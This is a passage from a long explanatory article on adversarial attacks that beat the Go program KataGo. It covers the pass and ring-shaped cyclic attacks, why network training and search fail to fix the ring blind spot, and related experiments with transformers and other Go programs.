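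The researchers then patched this weakness by hand. The patched KataGo may not pass while it has a legal move outside unconditionally safe territory. It also may not fill in that territory, because doing so could endanger its own stones. The pass attack lost all 1,600 games against this victim, which still played without search. This confirmed that the attack had been winning because KataGo passed too early.

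The patch relies on an algorithm that encodes knowledge of Go, and it makes games tediously long. Against the pass adversary, their average length rose from 95 moves to 421, about twice that of a professional game. The patch also creates a new weakness. In a standoff called seki, whichever side plays first loses its stones, so both should leave the area alone. The patched program may have no other move available, and then it must play there and lose its stones. One adversary, which started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up this situation. It beat the patched victim consistently but lost to the ordinary one. Any attack found against the patched KataGo must therefore be shown to work against the unpatched version too.

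### A ring-shaped trap

The researchers ran the training again, this time against patched victims. The curriculum now had 28 stages. It began with one of KataGo's earliest networks, worked up to Latest without search, and then gave Latest more and more visits, up to 131,072 per move. Once the victim was searching, the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance to the next stage.

The adversary developed the trap gradually. After about 220 million training steps, it was regularly beating Latest when Latest played without search. It did this by luring Latest into building a large group with few liberties, surrounded by stones that KataGo could have captured. This almost never worked against a victim using 4,096 visits. The adversary switched to rings at around 270 million steps, but it still struggled against victims with search until nearly 500 million. The final version was trained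 for 545 million steps.

Wang and colleagues annotate one of its games in detail. The victim, the patched Latest with 1,600 visits per move, plays Black. White's opening is so poor that Black's estimated chance of winning passes 90% before move 10, and a strong human would also consider Black well ahead.

At move 20 White starts to build a square group of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead. White otherwise plays close to the edges and lets Black take the centre. Black's stones gradually surround the square and join into a ring.

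White begins to surround the ring from outside at move 74. This takes more than a hundred moves, and none of it is hidden. Black often plays elsewhere, perhaps because it is so strong in this part of the board that it can usually ignore a few moves there safely. But the ring is now isolated between White's stones inside and outside it, and it is not guaranteed two eyes.

Black can still save the group as late as move 188 and would then win by a huge margin. According to the Go expert on the research team, the saving moves are so straightforward that even someone who had played for only a few months might find one. Black plays elsewhere instead. After White's move 189, the group can't be saved, and Black never recovers, although the game continues for another 109 moves. KataGo's network badly overrates the safety of ring-shaped groups like this one, probably because it counts the same liberties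 more than once.

The adversary risks nearly everything on this one capture, so its games tend to end in lopsided scores. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* lists ten sample games against the patched Latest at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

Both attacks look like this when sorted by victim and amount of search:

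| Attack | Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Latest | No search | 1,047 of 1,048 |
| Pass | Latest | 8 | 15.3% (87.8% with A-MCTS-R) |
| Pass | Patched Latest | No search | 0 of 1,600 |
| Cyclic | Latest | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| Cyclic | Latest | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| Cyclic | Patched Latest | 4,096 | 95.7% |

The cyclic adversary does slightly better against the unpatched program than against the patched one it trained on, so its success cannot be a side effect of the patch. The scoring dispute doesn't affect these wins either, because KataGo loses a huge group of stones and would lose under any rules humans use.

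The adversary's 97.3% win rate means that Latest with 4,096 visits has an exploitability of at least $2 \times 0.973 - 1 \approx 0.95$. So a program can be far stronger than any human on average and still get close to the worst possible score on this measure. More search did not remove the problem, since the adversary won most of its games even against 10 million visits per move.

The attack took much less computation than training KataGo, but still a substantial amount. The final adversary took about 2,223 V100 GPU-days to train, or 14% of the estimated minimum for Latest. It needed less than 2% as many games, but games against a victim that searches heavily take a lot of computation to generate. An earlier version, trained with only 7.6% of Latest's computation, already beat the patched Latest at 4,096 visits in 94% of games. A version trained with 4.7% won 64.6%.

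### Why this isn't better Go

A budget of 14% is large enough that the researchers might simply have found a more efficient way to train a strong player, since KataGo itself once matched a rival program with about a fiftieth of the computation. They acknowledged this possibility in principle and tested it by having people play the adversary.

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points with one colour and 65.5 with the other. FAR AI's *Human games* also records Wang's wins against the pass adversary, by 253.5 and 314.5 points. The researchers then put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and was rated at about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

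Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. A rating scale like Elo can't represent this circle. The adversary's 95.7% win rate against KataGo would correspond to a lead of about 540 points. KataGo rates around 4,500 with 512 visits and higher with 4,096, so the adversary would belong above 5,000, more than a thousand points ahead of the best human, yet it loses to beginners. The only sensible explanation is that it wins by provoking mistakes that KataGo makes and most other players don't.

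The tests against humans were flawed because the adversary's search still modelled its opponent as KataGo. A better model of human players might have helped it somewhat, but Wang and colleagues doubt it would have helped much, since their adversaries don't transfer well even between KataGo networks. For example, as the pass adversary trained against Latest, its win rate against the older network from the start of its curriculum fell to about 22%.

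Something similar happened during the cyclic adversary's training. Around the time it learned to beat Latest without search, it began to lose more often to one of KataGo's earliest and weakest networks. A player that was getting stronger overall would have lost to that network less often. The researchers' Go expert suspects that the weak network understood the threat no better than Latest did, but made many needless defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that some of them happened to save the group.

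The circle was surprising partly because, as the researchers note, Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. Such circles should therefore mostly disappear among strong players. That may hold for the opponents a strong program normally meets, but it was still possible to build a weak program that beats a strong one.

### Other Go programs

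A DeepMind team had already exploited a different program, which is one reason to doubt that KataGo was an unlucky exception. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers et al., 2022; preprint 2020) describes a learning method that searches for the best response to a fixed agent, and applies it to several games and several AlphaZero-based agents. Like adversarial MCTS, the method uses the opponent's policy during the search. Wang and colleagues say their own method is no major conceptual advance on it, and they see their main contribution as beating stronger victims.

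It is unclear how strong the Go victim in the DeepMind work was. It was a replica of AlphaZero with 800 visits per move, and it has never played KataGo or a human under known conditions. Wang and colleagues first judged it to be much weaker than the original AlphaZero, but accepted that its strength was comparable after corresponding with the DeepMind team. Their estimates of that strength ranged from the level of a top-300 human player to slightly stronger than Lee Sedol, depending on which other program they used as a reference point. The DeepMind paper gives little detail on how its winning strategy in Go worked, so the strategy may or may not have used the same weakness.

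A more direct test is to play the cyclic adversary against programs it was not trained to beat. With no further training, and with its search still simulating KataGo as the opponent, it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero playing with up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo playing with 80,000. Both programs are superhuman at these settings.

These rates are low, and some readers took them as evidence that the weakness is mostly KataGo's. Tony Wang, replying for the research team, argued that even 3.5% shows a flaw. A player who won that often against the world's top-ranked human would rate among the best 250 people alive, and these programs are stronger than any human. With only five wins, the true rate against ELF could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8%. But even 1% is hard to explain when the attacking program plays like a novice, especially since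 the wins came from the same ring-shaped trap.

### Winning without a computer

The clearest evidence that other programs share the weakness comes from a person. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the paper and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and then played the attack from memory, with no computer assistance. The method has three steps:

1. Build a small group and let the program surround it with a ring.
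2. Surround the ring from outside.
3. Make the capture certain before the program reacts.

Throughout, the attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

In a game against KataGo with 100,000 visits per move, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95, completing the ring was KataGo's best move. Pelrine finished the outer encirclement at move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. KataGo was using a network that David Wu had trained for a tournament, which was newer than Latest and at least as strong.

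Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits and won 6 of 9 games against it at 4,096 visits. Since a person who understood the attack could adapt it to Leela Zero, the trained adversary's 6.1% win rate against the same program probably reflects how closely its play was fitted to KataGo more than any resistance in Leela Zero.

On the public server KGS, Pelrine then played JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was the strongest program available there, and won 14 games out of 15. In the remaining game the capture succeeded, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine then beat it with head starts of three, five and nine stones given to the program. According to FAR AI, a top human with a nine-stone head start would win virtually every game against any opponent.

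## Why does the training loop leave the weakness in place?

KataGo played more than 50 million games against itself without learning that a surrounded ring of stones can die. The leading explanation, from its author David Wu, is that the network seems to have learned a way of counting liberties that works for nearly every group but fails on large rings, which are so rare in self-play that training puts almost no pressure on the network to learn a better one.

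### Counting liberties around a ring

The KataGo networks of 2022 were convolutional, so each layer updated every point on the board using only that point and its immediate neighbours. Information from further away had to travel one step at a time, over dozens of layers. Wu, who explained the hypothesis in an online discussion of the attack, compares this to a game of telephone.

Such a network can count a group's liberties by passing running totals along the stones in both directions. If a total of three reaches a stone from the east and the stone has one more liberty of its own, the network passes a total of four to the west. Adding the stone's own liberties to the totals arriving from each side gives the count for the whole group.

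Counting a group's liberties by passing messages from stone to stone works if the group branches like a tree, because only one path connects any two stones and each liberty is counted once. In a ring, a message about the same liberty arrives from both sides. It can also keep circulating, which increases the total each time it goes around.

Take a black ring of 16 stones with four liberties, each next to a different stone. Choose a stone on the ring for which these liberties lie two and five steps away clockwise, and four and seven steps away anticlockwise. If messages move one stone per layer, the count at this stone after $k$ layers is

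$$c(k) = \ell_0 + \sum_{d=1}^{k} (\ell_d + \ell_{-d})$$

where $\ell_d$ is the number of liberties next to the stone $d$ steps clockwise and $\ell_{-d}$ the number next to the stone $d$ steps anticlockwise. Sixteen steps in either direction lead back to the start, so a long sum counts everything again. If a white stone replaces the black stone on the far side, the messages stop there and the count stays correct.

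| Layers | Count in the closed ring | Count in the broken ring |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 24 | 12 | 4 |
| 40 | 20 | 4 |

Suppose the white stones around the closed ring have six liberties. White needs four moves to capture the ring and Black needs six to capture the stones around it, so Black loses the race even when moving first. But if the ring had 20 liberties, Black could ignore 14 white moves and still win. A program that relied on the count of 20 would play elsewhere while White closed in, much as KataGo does.

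The correct method is to count each empty point next to the group exactly once. To do this, the network would have to keep track of which points it had already counted, which takes more capacity and is harder to learn. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code that explores a graph without recording where it has been, which works only if the graph has no loops.

Small rings cause no trouble because a few layers are enough to recognise the ring of stones around a one-point eye as a single shape, and such eyes are extremely common.

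The real computation is surely messier than this sum. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's inputs already include liberty counts from a hard-coded routine, because Go programs sometimes failed to detect that they could capture a very large group on the next move. The double-counting would then have to distort the network's estimate of a group's longer-term safety. This may be why KataGo often detects the danger so late, sometimes only one move before it loses the ring.

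### What happens when the ring is broken

Wu's main evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudges. A ring can be broken without letting the stones inside escape, because two surrounding stones that touch only diagonally belong to different groups but can still block the way out. In many positions from the adversary's games, the misjudgement disappeared when Wu broke the ring this way. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the group inside.

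One reader objected that miscounting couldn't be the whole story, since KataGo solves other life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supports the hypothesis, because KataGo handles interior liberties well until there is a large ring, so the difficulty must come from the ring. Wu also ran the networks of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another independent replication of AlphaZero) on test positions, and all three badly misjudged the rings.

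Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the Latest network. They made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with a closed ring in only one of them. The change did not affect the safety of any group, the liberty counts or the best next moves, and it moved the score by at most a point. Yet many KataGo networks evaluated the two boards very differently.

The researchers then compared the network's internal activity on each pair, layer by layer. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared Latest with a later network whose training had included ring positions. The difference was fainter when the ring was safe for other reasons, and it disappeared in a control pair in which both rings were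 already broken.

Latest contains activity tied specifically to rings. But the study compared this activity without altering it, so it can't show that the channels in layer 26 cause the misjudgement. They may only reflect an earlier error, because networks trained on ring positions begin to diverge from Latest at around layer 16 and clearly do so by layer 21 or 22. An error that appears halfway through the network would fit the idea that messages need many layers to travel around a large ring, but it would also fit many other explanations.

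Two observations don't fit the simple version of the hypothesis. In the game that Wang and colleagues annotate, KataGo failed to save a ring that was still missing one stone. They suspect that the network treats a nearly closed ring as closed, but in the calculation above a gap stops the messages. Before the adversary learned to build rings, it was already beating Latest without search by capturing large groups, most of which were not rings. The network seems to misjudge large groups with few liberties more generally, with rings as the case where search fails too.

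Wu thinks there is a more than 70% chance that the general combination of a convolutional network and scarce data explains the weakness, even if the details of the explanation are wrong.

### How little the rings matter to the loss

Training minimises a loss averaged over positions from self-play. If a fraction $q$ of these positions contain a large ring in danger, the average is

$$L = (1-q)\,L_{\text{other}} + q\,L_{\text{ring}}$$

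so even an enormous error on rings hardly matters if $q$ is small enough. Wu estimates that large rings which aren't already safe for some other reason occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. Notable cases come up only every few years in top professional play, and are usually news in the Go world when they do.

Against the adversary, KataGo typically gives itself more than a 99% chance of winning for most of a game that it goes on to lose. On AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, 99% is a value of 0.98, so the squared error is

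$$(-1 - 0.98)^2 \approx 3.92$$

out of a possible 4. Suppose that 0.1% of self-play games contain such a ring and that it is in danger for a third of the moves. Then $q$ is about 0.00033, and the rings contribute about 0.0013 to the average. For comparison, a network that rated every position as even would have a value loss of 1. A tiny improvement on ordinary positions would reduce the loss as much as a complete cure for the blind spot.

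Even this figure is too high, because it assumes that someone captures every ring. In self-play the same network plays both sides. The side that could attack a ring also rates it as safe and usually leaves it alone, so the ring's owner wins and the result confirms the wrong evaluation. If only one ring in ten is captured, and nothing else decides these games, the owner's average result is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Correcting the prediction from 0.98 to 0.8 in all these positions would reduce the overall loss by about 0.00001. Learning exactly which rings are doomed would reduce it by 0.00013, but would require the more complicated way of counting.

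KataGo's loss has more terms than AlphaZero's, but they are all averaged over the same positions. The policy term doesn't correct the weakness either, because it trains the network to copy a search that usually relies on the same mistaken evaluations.

Even at a rate of 0.1%, large rings would appear in as many as 50,000 of 50 million games. A human beginner can learn the danger from a single explanation, but the loss weights each position only in proportion to its share of the data. Wu notes that after a few tenths of a percent of self-play games began from positions with rings already on the board, the network's predictions for many of these positions changed dramatically within two months. This suggests that such positions had been much rarer before.

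Wang and colleagues constructed a position by hand that shows a similar failure without a ring. Black has a row of separate groups and can win by answering each white threat with the obvious connection. The strategy is simple for a person, but the position looks nothing like a normal game. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time.

But rarity can't explain every blind spot. In a ladder, one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves, and the result depends on what lies at the far end. Ladders are often the first tactic a beginner learns, yet Go programs still misjudge them, even with thousands of visits per move. KataGo avoids the problem only because Wu added a routine that solves ladders and gives the network the answer. Ladders and large rings both depend on information from distant parts of the board, so the network's architecture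 might also contribute to the weakness.

### A Go player without convolution

A transformer can combine information from any two parts of the board within a single layer, so it does not need to pass totals from stone to stone. If convolution caused the weakness, a transformer should be free of it. Wu had no idea beforehand whether it would be.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment by keeping KataGo's inputs and outputs but replacing the convolutional layers between them with a vision transformer, which is designed for images and processes the board in patches of two by two points. They trained it only on games it played against itself, starting with 4 layers and increasing to 8 and then 16 as progress slowed. Training took 563 days of computation on a V100 graphics processor.

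The resulting transformer was weaker than KataGo but still very strong. With 32,768 visits per move, it had an estimated rating of 3,863, just below the highest human rating ever reached, and with 65,536 visits it was about 100 points stronger. It also won two of three games against professionals. FAR AI's *Vision transformer* attributes the loss mainly to a notoriously complicated opening. KataGo had once played this opening badly too, until Wu added variations by hand. The transformer's training did not include them, and self-play alone left the same gap.

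The ring-shaped trap also worked against the transformer. The adversary trained against KataGo won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, with no further training. After another 409 GPU-days of training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had beaten KataGo by hand, also beat the transformer with a ring.

Training the adversary took more than four times as much computation as training the transformer it attacked, including the adversary's original training against KataGo. The additional training alone took less computation than training the transformer, which had trained only briefly by the standards of Go programs.

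The adversary beat the transformer even on a 13×13 board, and Tseng and colleagues constructed a ring on an 11×11 board that the transformer misjudged at 512 visits. If the problem were that 16 layers are too few to analyse the whole board, the transformer should do much better on small boards, where there is less to analyse. Tseng and colleagues don't think slightly more depth would help, although they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

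The experiment shows that the weakness can arise without convolution. FAR AI goes further and says it rules out convolution as the root cause, but a transformer may also learn a shortcut, perhaps a different one, that is right in 99.9% of games. The result is evidence against the account of messages travelling from neighbour to neighbour, at least as an explanation for every program, but not against the argument from rarity.

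Architecture does seem to make some difference. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested ResTNet, a hybrid that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They compared a version with ten blocks of layers to a purely convolutional network of the same depth:

| | Convolutional | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Error in judging who will own the ring (0 is perfect, 4 is the worst possible) | 2.58 | 1.07 |
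| Successful attacks by the cyclic adversary | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The hybrid fell for the trap about a third as often, and its improvement on ladders suggests that it is generally better at using information from across the board. The test was fairly easy on the defender, though. Every game began from one of 24 positions in which a ring already existed, and the adversary had not trained against either network. The same adversary won only 2.5% of its games against the vision transformer before further training, and 78% after it. So the 23.91% measures how well the hybrid resists an attack designed for another program, and an attack trained against the hybrid might do considerably better.

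### Vulnerability during training

Tseng and colleagues also tested the transformer at different stages of its training, along with a small convolutional network that they trained in much the same way for comparison. Both became vulnerable to the cyclic attack early on, lost to the adversary more often as they got better at Go, and showed no sign of recovering. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer, so the transformer may be slightly more robust at equal strength.

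Each time the researchers moved to a larger transformer, they started it from random weights and first trained it on games played by the smaller one. Its vulnerability was low at the start and rose quickly during this stage, before it had played any games of its own, so learning from the previous network's games was enough to reproduce the weakness. The training data may pass the mistake itself from one network to the next. Or the games may contain too few dangerous rings, so that each new network arrives at the same shortcut independently.

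The networks may have become more vulnerable without getting worse at evaluating rings. An adversary trained against strong programs relies on their habits, such as leaving an apparently safe group alone. A weak network can accidentally save the group by making a needless defensive move. Learning to avoid such moves makes a program stronger against every opponent except this adversary.

Earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues also suggest that the details of the weakness change during training. They trained one adversary against Latest and another against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Each adversary did better against its own target than against the other network, even though Latest is much stronger.

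### Can self-play get stuck?

Tseng and colleagues rule out convolution and name self-play as a likely remaining cause. The proofs that self-play leads to unexploitable play apply to idealised versions of it. In one version, fictitious play, each player finds the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. Real programs only approximate the best response, and they mostly train against their own current versions.

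Rock-paper-scissors shows why the average matters. If each new strategy only has to beat the latest one, paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. Each of these strategies has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible, because another option always beats it. But each option appears a third of the time, and a player who chose among them at random in those proportions would have an exploitability of 0. Training that forgets old strategies can cycle indefinitely, even though every new version beats the one before it.

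In Go, something similar could happen if the network cannot represent rings properly. One participant in the discussion with Wu imagined an attacker who builds rings in the top left corner. The program learns to avoid rings there, so the attacker moves to another corner. By the time the attacker returns to the first corner, the program has forgotten what it learned there. It cannot avoid rings everywhere, because nobody can win at Go that way. On this view, architecture and self-play both contribute to the weakness, because the architecture prevents the program from learning the general defence and self-play then cycles through partial ones.

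This explanation depends on an attacker who keeps looking for rings, but ordinary self-play has none. KataGo is more likely to be stuck than cycling, because while the same network plays both sides and overrates rings, it gains little by learning to attack or defend them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing a single opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration and trap the program in a local equilibrium like this one. Other training methods use a more varied set of opponents for this reason.

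The argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that strong Go play is nearly transitive also points towards stalling. If the better of two strong players nearly always wins, self-play should improve steadily instead of going in circles, and KataGo's rating did rise steadily. But a program can improve against every competent opponent it meets without being trained to beat an incompetent one that builds rings.

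Ju and colleagues' comparison gives reason to doubt that the weakness depends on self-play. Both of their 19×19 Go networks learned from a million games between strong human players rather than from self-play, and the convolutional network still lost to the trap in about 70% of games. That network was far weaker than KataGo, so some of those losses may have had ordinary causes. But dangerous rings are rare in human games too, so if their rarity is the main problem, a network trained on human games should have much the same weakness.

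### When the attacker removes legal moves

In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) attacked self-play programs in a different way, by training an attacker to delete some of the victim's legal actions before the victim chose one. The victims played two small grid games and simplified poker games with between 6 and 5,531 distinct decision situations. In the largest poker game, the victim lost an average of 3.00 units per hand to a trained attacker, compared with 0.63 when the deletions were random.

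The adversaries in Go cannot delete their opponent's moves, so KataGo remains free to make the move that would save it. An attacker who can delete that move changes the rules, and even a perfect player might then lose. It is therefore not surprising that Kujur's victims failed to recover when they continued to train under the restrictions.

Kujur also reports that self-play makes the damage worse, which would be more relevant to KataGo. In the smallest poker game, the victim's average result was −0.975 when both sides kept learning through self-play and −0.841 against a frozen opponent. The margins of error are 0.09 and 0.36 respectively, so the ranges overlap and the difference could easily be due to chance.

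### Open questions

Nobody has yet found the counting method itself inside a Go network. A direct test would be to alter the channels that Wang and colleagues identified and see whether KataGo evaluates rings better while its other evaluations stay the same.

It is also unclear whether a larger transformer would do better, since the one that Tseng and colleagues attacked had little training and probably could have improved with more. The same architecture was an estimated 277 Elo points stronger when trained on KataGo's games instead of its own. KataGo has used transformers since August 2026, but Wu had begun adding ring positions to its training long before then. If these networks resist the attack, it will be hard to tell whether the architecture or the data is responsible.

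Separating the effect of rarity from that of self-play would take a different experiment. Identical networks would learn from sets of games that differ in how many dangerous rings they contain and in whether they come from self-play or from other players. If rarity is the main cause, the number of rings should matter much more than who played the games.

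## Does more search remove the weakness?

KataGo's misjudgement of rings begins in its network, but KataGo normally searches before it moves, and search is meant to catch the network's mistakes. Unlimited search would certainly catch this one, but practical amounts often don't. With 10 million visits per move, KataGo still lost 72% of its games to the cyclic adversary.

### Why unlimited search would work

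Under rules that forbid repeating a position, every game of Go must end. The tree of possible continuations is therefore finite, and the rules can score the position at the end of each branch. MCTS would eventually reach all these endings, because its selection formula never gives up on a move for good. Suppose the average value of a move $c$ is lower than that of the best move by a gap $\Delta(c)$. The search returns to $c$ whenever the move's exploration bonus exceeds the gap, so the number of visits to $c$ is roughly

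$$N(c) \approx \frac{c_{\text{PUCT}}\,P(c)\,\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{\Delta(c)}$$

With $c_{\text{PUCT}}$ at 1.1, a move with a prior of 1% and a gap of 0.1 gets about 11 of the first 10,000 visits and about 110 of the first million. Its visit count grows without limit, so the search eventually explores even a bad-looking move to any depth. But its share of the visits drops from 0.11% to 0.011%, so the averages come to depend almost entirely on the best play by both sides. In the limit the value network stops mattering, because the search reaches the end of the game and the rules determine the result. Wang and colleagues accept that a program with infinite search would never make a mistake.

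The guarantee doesn't cover how long this takes. Go has so many positions that any practical search relies on the network for nearly everything, including choosing which few positions to examine.

### What search did against each attack

The pass attack stops working once KataGo does even a little search. At 32 visits per move, a quarter of what KataGo needs to be superhuman, the adversary can no longer exploit it, even if the adversary also searches more. The refutation is only two passes away, and a single visit to that line returns −1, whereas the network's estimate was almost +1.

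Against the cyclic attack, search helps much more slowly:

| KataGo's visits per move | Multiple of the 128 visits needed for superhuman play | Games the cyclic adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 32 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | About 7,800 | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | About 78,000 | 72% of 50 |

The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo won all its games against top professionals with less than a hundredth as much search. KataGo also still loses by large margins. Of the eight sample games at 10 million visits in FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won six, by 89.5 to 167.5 points, and lost two, by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

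An appendix to the paper gives the adversary's win rate at 10 million visits as 76.7% rather than 72%, probably because the figure was left over from an earlier version. The difference hardly matters, because with 50 games the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The drop from 82% to 72% could also be due to chance. The researchers ran the largest searches on 1,024 parallel threads to finish the games in a reasonable time, which makes each visit somewhat less useful.

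The decline in the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 72% looks real, but it is small for the amount of search added. In Elo terms, the adversary's lead fell from about 620 points to about 160. KataGo gained around 460 points by doubling its search a little over 11 times, or about 40 points per doubling. In ordinary play, a doubling adds nearly 150 points, although that estimate comes from searches of up to 80,000 visits and the gains may be smaller beyond that.

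### Does KataGo see the danger?

A lower win rate for the adversary doesn't prove that KataGo judges rings better when it searches more. Wang and colleagues point out that the adversary plans as if KataGo were playing straight from its policy network, an assumption that becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. The adversary had also never trained against a victim with more than 131,072 visits. Or KataGo might build fewer rings when it searches more, which would lower the adversary's win rate even if KataGo judged rings just as badly.

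The adversary's poor model of KataGo does seem to matter. Against KataGo with 1 million visits, it lost nine games out of 50, and in five of those it had trapped a ring and then let it escape. When the researchers had the adversary simulate KataGo's search in these five positions, it found the winning move every time. In three of them, it needed no more than 100 simulated visits per KataGo turn. Winning all five games would have raised its record to 46 out of 50, or 92%. Some of the protection that search appears to give KataGo therefore comes from the adversary's mistakes.

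To test KataGo's judgement more directly, the researchers took ten games that it had lost at 1,600 visits per move. Their Go expert found the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won, and they reran the search from there with more visits. They did the same for six especially short traps, in which the capture comes three moves after the fatal mistake.

| Visits | Found a winning move (ten positions) | Found a winning move (six short traps) |
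|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

The zeros in the top row are by design, since these are positions where KataGo went wrong at 1,600 visits. The rest of the table is good evidence that search improves KataGo's judgement, because the board is the same each time and the adversary plays no part. The one short trap that still worked at 500,000 visits also worked at 1 million, but KataGo found the right move at 2.5 million.

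All these positions come from games against an older version of the adversary, which had trained against victims with at most 256 visits. Further training against stronger victims seems to have taught it to set deeper traps. In 25 of the older version's wins, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance. In 25 wins by the final version against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves, and the gap was never shorter than five. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance ($p = 0.014$).

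The researchers also took five positions from random games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move and gave it 1 billion visits in each position. It still chose a losing move in all five. Since the positions come only from games that KataGo lost, we can't use them to estimate how often such a search would fail. But some of these traps still work at 1 billion visits, which is a thousand times the original search and about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other.

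### How search inherits the network's mistake

An example with invented numbers shows why so many visits can achieve so little. KataGo is playing Black and has one last chance to save a ring. Its policy network gives the saving move a probability of 2% and playing elsewhere 98%. If Black plays elsewhere, White can capture the ring in three moves, whatever Black does in between.

The policy network also gives each of White's attacking moves 2%, because attacking a safe group would waste time, and White's alternative at each turn gets the other 98%. The value network gives Black 0.98 as long as the ring is on the board and −1 once it is gone. Suppose, for now, that the search also starts every unvisited move at 0.98.

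Since all the values are equal, they cancel out of the selection formula and only the exploration bonuses matter. White's first attacking move gets a visit when

$$\frac{0.02\,\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1 + 0} > \frac{0.98\,\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1 + N_{\text{other}}}$$

which happens once the alternative has had about 49 visits. From then on, the attacking move gets about one visit in 50. The same is true of the second attacking move and the third, so the search first sees the capture after roughly

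$$50 \times 50 \times 50 = 125{,}000 \text{ visits}$$

Until then, every visit has returned 0.98. That includes about 2,500 visits to the saving move, which looks no better than playing elsewhere.

Once a visit returns −1, the third attacking move looks far better for White than its alternative, and the search concentrates on it. The second attacking move then starts to look good, followed by the first. At the top of the tree, the average value of playing elsewhere begins to fall, and nearly all new visits go to the saving move. But if KataGo plays the move with the most visits, it won't choose the saving move until that move makes up a deficit of about 120,000 visits, which happens at about 250,000 total visits.

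The total depends heavily on the length of the attack and on how unlikely each attacking move seems to the policy network:

| Attacking moves White needs | Visits before the search sees the capture, at 10% per move | At 2% per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 6.25 million |
| 5 | 100,000 | 312.5 million |

An adversary that can make its trap one move longer therefore gains far more than a victim that doubles its search.

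The example leaves out two things that make the real problem harder. KataGo starts an unvisited move $c$ below the average of the position it comes from, according to

$$V(c) = V(\text{parent}) - \beta\sqrt{P_{\text{visited}}}$$

where $P_{\text{visited}}$ is the total probability that the policy gives to the moves already tried, and $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta$ at 0.2, each attacking move gets its first visit after about 165 visits instead of 50, and the search first sees the capture after about 400,000.

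Black also has many more than two moves to choose from. When every move appears to win, the search has little basis for favoring one and spreads its visits widely. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum, one participant ran KataGo on a position from one of the adversary's games. Every available move got at least 50 of the first 10,000 visits, even though a setting that deliberately widens the search was switched off. The search must then find White's attack separately after each of these moves.

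The example is too pessimistic in one respect. KataGo's network often detects the danger a move or so before the capture, so the search doesn't always have to reach the capture.

### Errors that search can correct

Search can correct a wrong evaluation by averaging it with others, or by looking far enough ahead to replace it with a better one. Averaging, which Silver and colleagues rely on, works only on errors that differ from position to position. Suppose each evaluation is wrong by a shared amount $b$ plus a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the random parts are independent, the typical error of an average over $n$ evaluations is

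$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.4$ and 1,600 evaluations, the random part of the error shrinks to 0.01. But if every position in the tree contains the same ring and the network overrates all of them by 1.5, the average is still too high by 1.5.

Search corrects a shared error only when it reaches positions where the network doesn't make that error, such as those where the ring has already been captured. The distance to such a position matters much more than the size of the error. In the pass attack, the network was about as wrong as it could be, yet a few dozen visits corrected it. A ladder has almost no branches, but its outcome may be too many moves away for the search to reach. Rings are hard because the network gives the capture a low probability at every step, so the search rarely follows the line that leads to it.

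### What the next network can learn

Distillation can pass on a correction only if the search finds one. KataGo's self-play uses far less search than most of these positions require. According to Wu, its full searches used 600 visits at the start of training, then 1,000, and 1,500 once volunteers took over, alongside smaller searches of 100 to 250 visits.

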